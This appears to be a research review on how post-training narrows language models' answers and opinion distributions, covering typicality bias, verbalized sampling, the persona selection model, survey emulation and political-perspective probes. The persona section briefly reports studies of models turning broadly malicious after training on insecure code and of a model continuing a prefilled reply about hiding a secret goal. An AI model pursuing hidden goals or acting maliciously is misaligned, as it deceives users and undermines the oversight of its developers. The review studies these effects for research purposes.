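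The researchers tried several ways to restore the variety. They raised the temperature, sampled from more of the unlikely tokens, and started some reviews at a temperature of 10 that fell to 1.2 over the first 50 tokens. They also asked the models to write as one of ten named people. None of these was enough. Because high temperatures produce garbled reviews, the researchers had to discard those before measuring, which may also have removed some unusual but readable ones.

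In an extreme case, Santurkar's team found that text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences, gave a probability of over 99% to the answer that it approved of Joe Biden. But the study compared models with survey respondents, so this figure alone can't show whether the narrowing happened in post-training or earlier.

### Models before and after post-training

A more direct test is to give the same prompts to a base model and its post-trained version. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) did this in *Narrowing the Horizon* for eight families of open models, including Olmo 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3. They used 64 wordings of a request for the best or most promising response to climate change, and sampled 50 answers to each. A second model extracted the solutions from each answer, and the team sorted these into 48 topics, with 89% accuracy on a manual check.

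Most measures of diversity give a single number, which can't show what has disappeared. Peter and colleagues therefore also estimated how post-training changes the odds that an answer mentions each topic, controlling for the model family and the wording of the prompt. Suppose a base model mentions nuclear power and tree planting in 10 of 50 answers each, and its post-trained version mentions nuclear power in 2 and tree planting in 18. The total is still 20 mentions, but a reader is much less likely to come across nuclear power.

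The study reports that narrowing affects which climate solutions the models present, and that a model specialised in climate questions can help preserve a broader range. It measures which solutions the models mention, not whether they support them, so it complements surveys of opinion. Many of its questions call for an answer "in a sentence", which leaves little room to mention several solutions.

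Peter and colleagues consider their comparison conservative because a base model has already lost some of the diversity of human opinion. This is true only if base models aren't more varied than people. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models are, depending on the model and the dataset, and that further training on examples can bring their diversity closer to the target whether it starts too high or too low. Peter and colleagues' extraction step removes irrelevant text, but it can't remove plausible solutions that a base model produces too often.

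The result also shows that the stages of post-training can have different effects. Training on example responses uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, so the model learns the frequencies of the examples, and varied examples can produce varied output. Training on preferences does not aim to match frequencies, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that earlier work has shown it to reduce diversity.

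Using several assistants may not restore the missing variety. Jiang and others (2025), cited by Peter and colleagues, found that models repeat themselves and also resemble one another. Wright and others (2026) found that 27 models produced a narrower set of claims than a basic web search.

### How a preference for typical text sharpens a distribution

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the narrowing to the people who rate responses. Psychologists have found that people tend to like and believe text more when it is familiar and easy to process. If raters do this too, their ratings contain what the paper calls typicality bias, a preference for conventional text regardless of its quality.

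The effect on a model follows from the usual method of preference training. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the ones they prefer. Training then maximises the average reward, less a penalty for moving away from the base model:

average of r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(y) is the reward for a response y, π₀ is the base model's distribution over responses to the prompt, π is the new distribution, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another gains nothing. This requires r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) to have the same value for every response, which gives

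π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

If all responses earn the same reward, π equals π₀ and the base model's spread survives intact. Now suppose that the reward consists of a response's quality, q(y), and a bonus for typical text. The base model's log-probability is a natural measure of how typical a text is, so

r(y) = q(y) + α log π₀(y)

where α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the solution gives

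π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · e^(q(y)/β)

Among responses of equal quality, the last factor cancels, leaving the base distribution raised to a power above 1. When α equals β, the power is 2, and a 60/40 split becomes 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69/31. A split of 60/30/10 becomes 78/20/2, so the rarest view loses the largest fraction of its share. This is the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.5, but over whole responses instead of single tokens.

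However, the power applies to the probability of each text, and one view can be worded in many ways. Suppose the 60% view has six equally common wordings, at 10% each, while the 40% view has only one. Squaring the probability of each wording gives the majority view a total of 6 × 0.01 = 0.06 and the minority view 0.16, so after normalising, the minority view has 73% of the probability. A preference for typical text therefore favours views with a standard wording, which may not be the most common views.

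Raters' own opinions can have a larger effect than typicality. *Verbalized Sampling* cites work by Xiao and others showing that this kind of training tends to amplify majority preferences, and a short calculation shows how strongly. Reward models usually assume that if two responses differ in reward by d, the odds that raters prefer the higher-scoring one are e^d. If 60% of raters prefer the response that supports a policy, the odds are 1.5 and d is 0.41. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the model's odds of supporting the policy by e^(d/β), or about 58. A base model that supports the policy 60% of the time would then support it 99% of the time, even without typicality bias. With β = 1, it would do so 69% of the time. A similar effect could explain a 99% approval of Biden, though this calculation doesn't establish that it does.

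### Evidence for typicality bias

To test for the bias, the team used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more helpful response tended to be more probable under a base model. The team estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. When one response was more typical than the other by one standard deviation, the odds that raters found it more helpful were 1.42 to 1.47 times as high.

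The association is clear, but matching answers on correctness leaves other differences in quality. A well-organised answer may be both more helpful and more probable under a base model, and raters who prefer it for its organisation aren't biased. Another comparison in the paper makes it harder to attribute the whole effect to human psychology. Across four datasets, five base models gave the preferred response in a pair a higher probability in 52% to 62% of cases. In the dataset that GPT-4 labelled, the range was 58% to 60%, compared with 52% to 56% in a set of summaries that people rated.

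The power is also uncertain. The derivation uses the log-probability of a whole response, while the test uses the average per token. If raters respond to the average, the power for a response of L tokens is 1 + α/(βL). With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, this is 6.7 for a one-token answer but 1.06 for a 100-token answer, which would turn a 60/40 split into 61/39. The estimate of α comes from full responses, so applying it to one-token answers is a guess. The test also doesn't involve opinions, and raters who like familiar phrasing may not like familiar political positions.

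Typicality bias therefore plausibly contributes, but the measured α does not show that it causes most of the narrowing. *Verbalized Sampling* itself describes the bias as one cause that worsens others, such as reward models that can't represent diverse preferences.

### Asking for several answers at once

The same paper proposes a remedy called verbalized sampling, which needs no further training. In its opening example, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee tells the same one each time, because that joke is the most likely response. If the user instead asks for five jokes with their probabilities, the most likely response is a list of different jokes.

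The paper distinguishes three kinds of request. If a model always gives its most likely output, asking for one answer returns the base model's most likely answer. Asking for a list and picking from it at random gives each listed answer an equal chance. Asking for probabilities as well, and picking answers in proportion to them, could recover the base model's distribution. The proof of this last claim shows that a list with the right probabilities would contain the whole distribution, but not that a model will write the right probabilities.

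In experiments on creative writing, verbalized sampling increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. The table gives the average scores for how different the texts were in meaning. The figures in brackets are people's ratings of pairs of texts, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer at a time | List of answers | List with probabilities |
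|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 (1.90) | 18.3 (2.07) | 21.9 (2.39) |
| Stories | 22.2 (2.74) | 29.6 (2.76) | 34.7 (3.06) |
| Jokes | 30.0 (1.83) | 58.8 (2.93) | 62.5 (3.01) |

Asking for a list accounts for most of the gain in automatic scores, and for almost 90% of it in jokes. Human raters saw a similar pattern for jokes, but they noticed little difference in poems and stories until the request included probabilities. Larger models gained more, but smaller ones sometimes wrote worse texts. Generating several candidates also takes more computation.

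A test with simulated conversations comes closer to measuring whether the variety is realistic. The model played a person while another model tried to persuade it to give to charity, and the test compared its donations with those of real participants. Verbalized sampling brought the distribution of donations closer to the human one. GPT-4.1 with verbalized sampling did about as well as a small model trained on the human conversations.

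A later paper, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), found that GPT-4o and Llama 8B covered more of a set of answers when simply asked to generate all the answers to a question than when given the original verbalized-sampling prompt. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 93% with the simple prompt and 78% with verbalized sampling, while Llama 8B covered 92% and 89%. Adding probabilities to the simple prompt made little difference for Llama and lowered GPT-4o's coverage to 87%.

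Coverage rises when a model names more answers, whatever their shares. The reply therefore weakens the case for verbalized sampling as a way to get more ideas, but it doesn't test whether the stated probabilities are accurate. For opinions, testing that means comparing the probabilities with real surveys, as Grief-Albert and colleagues did with stated percentages.

Other remedies change the training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes Spectrum Tuning, which trains a model on varied valid outputs, and DivPO, which selects training responses to keep good but rare ones. If the narrowing happens in preference training, these methods address its cause more directly than a prompt can.

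### The persona selection model

The derivation treats post-training as a change in the probabilities of responses. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe it as a change in who is writing. The three work at Anthropic, and they present the idea as a synthesis of earlier work, including that of Andreas and of Shanahan and colleagues. Their account makes two main claims:

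1. In pretraining, a model learns to simulate many personas, based on real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its corpus.
2. Post-training refines the model's picture of one of them, the Assistant, and people who use an AI assistant mostly interact with this persona.

On this account, each training example is evidence about the Assistant. When post-training rewards a reply, characters who would have written it become more probable and the others become less so. A prompt changes the probabilities of different writers in a similar way, but the changes from post-training remain after the conversation ends. A prompt can still affect which version of the Assistant appears.

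Most of the evidence comes from cases where training on one subject changed a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then stated that the United States has 38 states, as the country did in the 19th century. The only connection is that the same kind of person would write both. Marks and colleagues explain several other results in the same way, such as the broad misbehaviour that can follow from training on insecure code. That effect disappears if the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, because writing it is then no longer a sign of bad character.

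Training a model on text about an assistant can also change how the assistant behaves. Berglund's team trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model replied in German, although the training included no examples of such replies. Tice and others (2026) found that assistants behaved better when the pretraining text included more descriptions of well-behaved AI systems, and worse when it included more descriptions of harmful ones.

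Traces of the corpus also appear in ordinary use. Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" as if it were human. When the researchers started Claude Opus 4's reply with words about hiding a secret goal, it continued with making paperclips, a common goal of dangerous AIs in fiction. Anthropic is unlikely to have rewarded either response. Marks and colleagues also cite studies of models' internal activations. Some of these studies suggest that the Assistant draws on representations of characters that the model learned before post-training.

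Nearly all of these results came before the paper, and one can often think of a persona that fits a result after seeing it. If training on insecure code had made models careless instead of malicious, the same account could have explained that result too, because many careless programmers write insecure code. The bird names are stronger evidence, since it is hard to think of a modern group whose members use such names and believe the United States has 38 states. Predictions made before an experiment would be even more convincing.

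Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is, and some results fit it poorly. In one test, a user's message offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless task if a coin landed heads and a harmful one if it landed tails, but broke off before giving the result. The model continued the user's sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the base model gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. Post-training had therefore affected how the model continued the user's text as well as the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into other text, or that the model may have acquired preferences of its own, separate from any persona.

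They also note that a small share of the features researchers find in post-trained models is new, and that inherited features may be easier to interpret, which would make the evidence for their account look stronger than it is. They expect that much more post-training could make models less like any persona in the corpus. Their impression is that the account did not become less useful during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training, but they did not measure this.

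### Fewer answers or a different writer

On a simpler account, post-training only lowers the entropy of the base model's answers, as raising their probabilities to a power above 1 does. The two accounts predict different results on opinions. The table uses the earlier example, in which group A wrote 70% of the text on a subject and group B wrote 30%, and adds a second claim.

| | Agreement with claim 1 | Agreement with claim 2 |
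|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 50% |
| Group B | 20% | 95% |
| Base model | 69% | 64% |
| After squaring the base model's probabilities | 83% | 75% |
| After selecting group A (99% of the weight) | 89% | 50% |
| After selecting group B (99% of the weight) | 21% | 95% |

Squaring moves each answer further in the direction it already leaned. Selecting a group can also reverse a majority, as selecting B does on claim 1, or make answers more even, as selecting A does on claim 2.

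Llama 2's favourable reviews of unpopular books look like such a reversal, and so does the leftward shift that Aldahoul and colleagues found in post-trained models. They scored each model by its most frequent answer to each question over ten runs, which lower entropy alone should not change. But this evidence isn't decisive, because when a base model is nearly evenly split, the most frequent answer in ten runs often won't be the model's most likely one. Such errors pull the base model's score towards the centre. Lower entropy would remove them and expose a lean that was already there. Repeating the comparison with several hundred runs per question would show how much of the shift remains.

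Persona selection doesn't explain 99% approval of Biden if the selected persona is a group such as liberals, because liberals disagree among themselves. That figure could result from selecting a group and then sharpening its answers, or from selecting something like an individual, who gives the same answer every time.

The accounts are also closer mathematically than they appear. The solution π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If raters reward what a certain kind of writer would say, training raises the weight on that kind of writer, and if they also reward typical text, training sharpens the resulting distribution. But the formula treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't predict that training on bird names will change an answer about the number of states, as the persona selection model does. Lower entropy therefore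 explains at most part of what post-training does, although it may account for much of the lost variety on any one question.

### When narrowing is useful

Matching the corpus is a poor goal for questions with a right answer. If 40% of the solutions to a problem in the training text are wrong, an assistant that matched the corpus would get the problem wrong 40% of the time. Marks and colleagues point out that base models can write good code but often don't, because good code isn't always the most probable continuation. Peter and colleagues say that narrowing is not a problem in itself, since making answers more accurate and less toxic may leave fewer likely answers.

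Even correct answers can be too similar. Wu and colleagues warn that if programmers at many companies receive nearly the same code, their programs may share the same security flaws. A narrow choice of algorithms can therefore harm programmers as a group even when it benefits each of them individually.

On contested questions, a model can show a range of views across its answers or within each one. A base model that matches a 60/40 split may give 60 users in 100 an argument for one side and 40 an argument for the other, so each user reads only one view. An assistant that gives everyone both sides shows each user more, but a study that compared 100 of its answers would find almost no diversity. Identical answers are therefore a problem mainly when each one takes one side or offers one solution, as Llama 2's book reviews did. They are also a problem for researchers who use a model to simulate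 a population, because they need answers that disagree.

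## The difference between stating a spread of opinion and producing it

When post-trained models simulate survey respondents, their answers vary too little, but the models are often much better at estimating what percentage of a population would choose each answer. A model can therefore have learned how opinions are distributed without reproducing that distribution when it answers.

### Stated percentages and sampled answers

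Meister and colleagues measured this gap with two sets of opinion questions and a new set about books, in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read each of 26 titles. Five post-trained models tried to match the answers of particular groups, such as Democrats or people in a given country. They either stated percentages or wrote a row of 30 letters, such as ABBBAAB, as if 30 members of the group had answered. These are the average total variation distances from the real answers:

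| Model | Stated percentages | Row of 30 letters | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 21% |
| Anthropic's Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | 21% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 35% |
| Anthropic's Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | 44% |

Part of the increase is chance, because even 30 draws from the real answers miss by 0.115. If this sampling error is independent of the error in what the model has learned, the two combine roughly as the square root of the sum of their squares. Chance would then raise GPT-3.5's error from 0.291 to about 0.31, which is nearly its whole increase, and GPT-4's from 0.229 to about 0.26, which is around half. It would raise Opus's error only to about 0.25, so chance doesn't explain most of that model's increase.

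The stated percentages aren't especially accurate either. On the US survey questions and the books, GPT-4 had an average error of 0.204, compared with 0.250 for people who guessed the same distributions. Meister and colleagues consider human performance a low bar here, since people are known to misjudge the views of their political opponents.

A row of letters is also an easy form of sampling because the model can balance each new letter against those already written, whereas a simulated survey usually makes a separate request for each respondent. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested separate requests with GPT-4o. When the prompt asked for A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, all 200 answers were A. The model gave only B when the percentages were swapped, so the instruction did affect its answers.

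Raising the temperature can't fix this. In some of their tests, the log-odds of the top answer over the runner-up exceeded 14, or odds of more than a million to one. Temperature divides the log-odds, and a 70/30 split has log-odds of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, so turning a gap of 14 into that split would require a temperature of about 16.5. OpenAI allows at most 2, which would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one.

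When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe such distributions instead, it was almost exactly right, but it only had to repeat percentages given in the prompt. Their test on 100 Pew survey questions is more informative because the model had to supply the percentages itself. GPT-4o answered each question as 100 different personas, described by race, sex, age, education, income and party, and the combined answers were off by 0.46 on average. When it was asked once for the percentages, with no personas, its answers were off by 0.22. Replacing the personas with the profiles of people who had actually answered each question didn't help, with an error of 0.48.

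They also repeated some of the questions 50 times for the same persona. In 57% of the combinations of persona and question, the answer never changed. A real person would mostly repeat an answer too, but each persona is defined by six traits that thousands of people share, and those people disagree. A model that gives the same answer every time does not reproduce that disagreement.

### Base and post-trained models on the same survey

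Grief-Albert and colleagues tested both emulation (answering as individual respondents) and estimation (stating the percentages) on three base models and their post-trained versions. The survey had 59 questions about economic inequality, each with four options. The seven conditions were the general public, Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and upper-income people.

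For emulation, the base models continued an interview transcript. To get a Democrat's answer, the researchers inserted an earlier exchange in which the participant says "I am a Democrat." They instructed the post-trained models to simulate such a participant and set those models' temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety. The first two columns of figures give the total variation distance from the survey, averaged over the conditions. The last column compares the differences between groups in the models' answers with those in real people's answers, where 1 would be a perfect match.

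| Model | Emulation | Estimation | Size of group differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.263 | 0.236 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 0.458 | 0.213 | 2.24 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.278 | 0.66 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.372 | 0.285 | 2.01 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.223 | 0.70 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.185 | 2.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | 0.142 | not tested |
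| Flat guess | 0.271 | 0.271 | not applicable |

In emulation, every base model beat its post-trained version in all seven conditions. The post-trained models did much worse than a flat guess of 25% for each option. Their answers also repeated the same phrases, with 8 to 14 times the base models' overlap in pairs of neighbouring words. In estimation, post-training helped two of the three models, and Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate.

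The base models reduced the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them. At these ratios, a real difference of 20 percentage points would become about 14 in a base model and 40 in a post-trained one. The doubling fits the stereotypes that other studies have found. One would expect the reduction if a single line about party is too little evidence to rule out other kinds of participant.

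The base models also got the pattern of differences roughly right. Over the 15 pairs of groups, the rank correlation between the models' differences and the real ones was 0.61 to 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 after post-training. These correlations are less certain than they would be with 15 independent pairs, because all the pairs come from the same six groups. Chance inflates the measured differences. Two samples of 100 answers from the same distribution over four options typically differ by about 0.1, so the base models may understate real differences by more than the table suggests.

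Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model plays an assistant that is playing a respondent, though they accept that a simple loss of variety could produce the same results. Jang and colleagues found a similar pattern when prompts stated the distribution to sample from. Three base models were off by about 0.2, and their post-trained versions by 0.34 to 0.54. Training one of these base models on trillions more tokens, mostly code and without instructions, did not increase its error, which suggests that additional training alone isn't the cause.

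### Why a flat guess is hard to beat

The base models' advantage in emulation is relative. On total variation distance they beat the flat guess in only 11 of 21 comparisons, and the largest base model did slightly worse than the flat guess on average. The results divide sharply by political group:

| Group | Average error of the three base models | Error of the flat guess | Comparisons the base models won |
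|---|---|---|---|
| Very liberal | 0.269 | 0.343 | 3 of 3 |
| Democrats | 0.252 | 0.325 | 3 of 3 |
| Republicans | 0.288 | 0.250 | 0 of 3 |
| Very conservative | 0.279 | 0.235 | 0 of 3 |

Most of the contrast in the last column comes from the flat guess, whose errors differ by 0.11 between the very liberal and the very conservative. Liberals' answers to these questions are further from an even spread, which makes the flat guess easier to beat. The models' own errors differ by only 0.01 between the two groups, so they hardly support the conclusion that base models have learned what liberals think about the economy but not what conservatives think.

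Sampling error also puts the models at a slight disadvantage, because a flat guess has none. A hundred answers drawn from the exact survey distribution would still miss it by about 0.07. In two of the ten cases where a model did worse than the flat guess, the gap was 0.005 or less. The other eight gaps were larger, so sampling error doesn't explain the overall result.

On Wasserstein distance, the base models won 20 of the 21 comparisons. The following invented answers show how both results can be true:

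| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 60% | 25% | 5% | | |
| Flat guess | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Model | 5% | 30% | 60% | 5% | 0.35 | 0.40 |

The model puts most answers in the middle of the scale, as people do, but it puts more of them on the wrong one of the two middle options. That may be enough to show whether a group leans for or against a policy, but it isn't enough to show how many people "strongly" support it.

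The advice to use base models for emulation and post-trained ones for estimation also depends on the choice of measure. All three base models were more accurate in emulation when scored by Wasserstein distance, but two of them were more accurate when stating percentages if scored by total variation.

### The judge, the survey date and the size of the models

Some of the confusion between neighbouring options may come from the judge, the second language model that matched free-text answers to the survey's options. A simulated participant's answer of "we get by" could match more than one description of a household's finances. When it is unclear how strongly a speaker feels, the judge could choose an option next to the right one, an error that counts fully towards total variation but only partly towards Wasserstein distance. When both the judge and a member of the research team found an option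 that fitted, they chose the same one 81% of the time.

The researchers also dropped 13% to 21% of the base models' answers because the judge rejected them as unusable. Dropping them would distort the results if answers on one side of a question were more likely to be garbled. But they also measured the probabilities that a range of Qwen3 models assigned to the option letters, which requires no judge, and the base versions again came closer to the survey.

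The survey date is a bigger problem for the absolute errors than for the comparison of base and post-trained models. The models' training text extends years past the 2019 survey, so a model could describe current opinion correctly and still score badly. Liu and colleagues studied the effect of time with 75 questions asked in three successive waves of the World Values Survey. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 stated percentages that were closest to those of the most recent wave. But that wave ran from 2017 to 2022, so the result doesn't show whether models describe opinion in 2019 or in 2025 better.

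The opposite problem is that Pew publishes its survey results, and a model may have read some of them. Claude Opus 4.6's low error of 0.142 could partly be recall, as GPT-4.1's knowledge of the Czech election result was. Recalling published percentages would improve estimation much more directly than emulation, which requires the model to turn them into individual answers. Questions from an unpublished survey would avoid both problems.

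The matched models are also small. Estimation improved with size, but emulation by the base models did not. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo model was the best emulator of the three. Three models from two families are too few to establish a trend.

### Turning stated percentages into answers

Meister and colleagues suggest having the model state the percentages and using separate software to draw the answers. This works well for a single question, because an ordinary random-number generator can reproduce a 70/30 split. Over several questions, it loses the connections between a person's answers. If half the population supports both of two policies and the other half opposes both, independent draws at 50% will produce a simulated population in which half the people support one policy and oppose the other, although no real person does.

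Emulation can preserve these connections, so Jang and colleagues tried to make it more varied. They randomly changed the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. This reduced GPT-4o's error from 0.46 to 0.36, still well above the 0.22 it achieved by stating percentages. The gaps between simulated Democrats and Republicans also followed the real gaps more closely, with the correlation rising from 0.57 to 0.68, so the added variation wasn't just noise. It is odd that shuffling the options would bring out real political differences, and Jang and colleagues have no explanation for it.

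Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, change the model itself. They use a form of reinforcement learning in which a model answers the same prompt many times and learns from how the answers compare. The reward cannot simply be a score for how closely the whole group of answers matches the target distribution, because the usual algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Every answer would get the same score, so every difference would be zero and the model would learn nothing.

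They therefore reward each answer separately:

reward = 2 × (target share of this answer − its share among the other answers)

Suppose the target is 70% "agree" and 30% "disagree", and only one answer in a group of 11 is "disagree". Each "agree" matches nine of the other ten answers, so its reward is 2 × (0.7 − 0.9) = −0.4. The "disagree" matches none, so its reward is 2 × (0.3 − 0) = 0.6. Training subtracts the average reward of −0.31 from each, then makes "disagree" much more likely and each "agree" slightly less likely. Arabi and colleagues prove that, before this subtraction, the average update reduces the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the target's. The subtraction slightly favours fewer different answers, but this effect shrinks as the group grows.

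The size of the reward matters for rare answers. With groups of 64, a reward that only indicated whether an answer was too common or too rare would push an answer with a target share of 0.1% up to about 1.1%. It would treat all sufficiently rare answers alike, because each appears either not at all or too often in such a small group.

They further trained a post-trained Qwen model with only 1.5 billion parameters. One set of runs used 800 prompts about drawing balls from urns and 800 based on the international survey questions that Durmus and colleagues collected. They tested the model on 18 survey questions left out of training and on the book preferences from Meister's team, a task it had never trained on. The errors below are total variation distances minus the error a perfect sampler would show by chance, so 0 is ideal.

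| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| New survey questions | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Book preferences | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| New urns and survey questions, percentages removed | 0.31 | 0.11 |

The first two rows show that the model learned to follow a stated distribution on new questions. Each prompt gave the percentage for every option, so these rows don't show that the model had learned anything about the opinions themselves. In the last row, the model had to infer the distribution from context, such as the respondent's country. However, that row combines survey questions with urns, and a model can calculate the right shares for an urn from the balls it contains, so it is unclear how much the model improved on opinions it had to supply itself. Any increase in variety would also reduce the error of a model that had been giving nearly everyone the same answer, so a useful comparison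 would be a guess that assigns every option equal probability.

The model also had limited ability to state distributions. In tests with standard statistical distributions, it usually named the type and parameters correctly, but the prompt had already given both. When it had to write out the probabilities of individual outcomes for new types of distribution, its lists were off by 0.71, as inaccurate as its samples. Training on the urns and surveys also lowered its score on a general knowledge test by 2.1 percentage points.

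A next step would be to have a larger model estimate the percentages for a group, train it to sample from its own estimates, and compare the samples with a survey outside its training data. This training could make the samples as accurate as the estimates, but no more accurate, since a model trained on wrong percentages would reproduce them.

### Disagreement among people and ignorance in the model

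To separate disagreement among people from a model's own ignorance, researchers who study uncertainty use a formula that *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) sets out:

H(y | x) = H(y | x, θ) + I(y; θ)

The left side is the total uncertainty about the answer y to a question x. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain if one knew the right parameters θ for the model. The second is the uncertainty about the parameters themselves, which shows up as disagreement between different plausible versions of the model. In the ideal case, five versions would behave like this:

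| | Probability of "yes" in the five versions | Total uncertainty | Within versions | Between versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People divide 60/40 and the models know it | 60%, 60%, 60%, 60%, 60% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| The models are guessing | 100%, 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |

The average probability of "yes" is 60% in both rows, so a single combined answer could not distinguish them. The comparison between versions can.

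A model that lacks the relevant information may not behave as in the second row, however. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) notes that such a model tends to spread its probability more evenly. If five versions are trained on the same inadequate text, all five may give 60%, and the formula would then attribute the whole spread to disagreement among people. Kalai's birthday is an example, since every version of a well-trained model with no information about it should spread its probability over the whole year.

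*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) tested the approach on a pool of question-answering datasets. It measured the first kind of uncertainty by how much a model's repeated answers varied, and the second by how much different models disagreed. When a model's answers hardly varied, the models disagreed more if the answer was wrong. Comparing models can therefore reveal confident mistakes that repeating the question would miss. But this gap in disagreement between right and wrong answers shrank as a model's own answers became more varied, and contested opinions should produce that kind of variation.

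Using different models has its own problems on opinion questions. Models trained on similar web text may share the same gaps and agree on the same wrong estimate. Their developers may also have trained them to take different positions on a subject they have all learned about equally well, and their disagreement would then look like ignorance.

Questions with several correct answers are another test, because a knowledgeable model's answers to them should vary. *MAQA* (2024) compared measures of uncertainty on these questions and on questions with one answer. It scored each measure by the chance that it rates a wrongly answered question as more uncertain than a correctly answered one. Scores fell on questions with several answers, as one would expect if legitimate variety raises measured uncertainty the way ignorance does. They fell less on an older set of ambiguous questions, probably because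 most of those still call for a single answer. A list of correct answers only partly resembles disagreement, though, since one person can accept everything on the list.

*Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2025) compares measures of a model's uncertainty with the answers people gave in surveys. It notes that the usual goal, confidence that matches the chance of being right, may not suit matching human uncertainty, because people can be completely certain whether or not they are correct. A measure that rises and falls with human disagreement would help predict which questions divide people, but it could also be high on a question the model knows little about.

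The spread of a post-trained model's sampled answers is a poor guide to what the model knows about the spread of opinion. On Jang and colleagues' 100 Pew questions, the error in GPT-4o's stated percentages was unrelated to the error in its answers as personas (a correlation of 0.008). On the 25 questions where its stated percentages were worst, they were off by 0.34, while its answers as personas were off by 0.49. Choosing those questions biases the comparison against the stated percentages, yet they were still more accurate, which is good evidence that lack of knowledge isn't the only reason sampling fails.

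Repeated estimates may better show whether a model has learned the spread of opinion. A model that has learned that a population is evenly divided should give a figure near 50% however the researcher words the request. One that has not might give 20%, then 85%, then 45%. Grief-Albert's team found that base models' estimates varied between attempts and averaged them. That variation could be compared with the errors on each question. Post-trained models would be harder to test this way because they may give the same figure every time, even if they have not learned the answer. A simple check would be to ask about an invented country. If a model consistently gives a 50/50 split for that country's citizens, a stable estimate for a real country is not enough to show that the model has learned anything about it.

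## What a model represents while it writes in someone's voice

A post-trained model's answers are a poor guide to what it has learned, so researchers also examine its activations as it writes. They have asked whether the activations show which political side a text is on, and whether a model playing a character with false beliefs still distinguishes true statements from false ones.

### Directions that track political perspective

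Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, prompted three post-trained models to write statements as each of 552 US politicians, made up of the president and the members of the 2019 to 2021 Congress. Each prompt gave little more than the politician's name. Political scientists use voting records to score these politicians from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and the researchers trained linear probes to predict the scores from the models' activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so its weights define a direction. The further the activations lie along that direction, the more conservative the predicted score.

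The team trained a separate probe for each attention head (a component that carries information between tokens), which meant 1,024 probes for Llama 2 7B, and tested them on politicians left out of the training. The first three columns of figures are rank correlations, which would equal 1 if the probes put everyone in the right order:

| Model | Politicians, best single head | Politicians, average of 32 heads | News outlets | Steering strength and rated slant |
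|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.854 | 0.870 | 0.798 | 0.607 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.846 | 0.864 | 0.764 | 0.396 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.861 | 0.885 | 0.720 | 0.381 |

Shuffling the scores among the politicians lowered the correlation to about 0.15, so the probes can't fit just any set of labels. More flexible, non-linear probes did hardly any better than linear ones.

Party accounts for much of the correlation. In a Congress with two parties of equal size, where every Democrat is to the left of every Republican, a probe that identified each politician's party but ordered the members of each party at random would reach 0.75. Reaching 0.87 requires a correlation of about 0.5 within each party. The probes therefore seem to separate moderates from radicals within each party, but much less reliably than they separate the parties.

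The models had probably read about these politicians' votes, so a probe might only pick up memorised facts about their names. To check this, Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without retraining them, to prompts that named 400 news outlets. The predictions followed the outlets' slant as rated by politically balanced panels, a result that memorised voting scores could not explain.

### What steering adds to a probe

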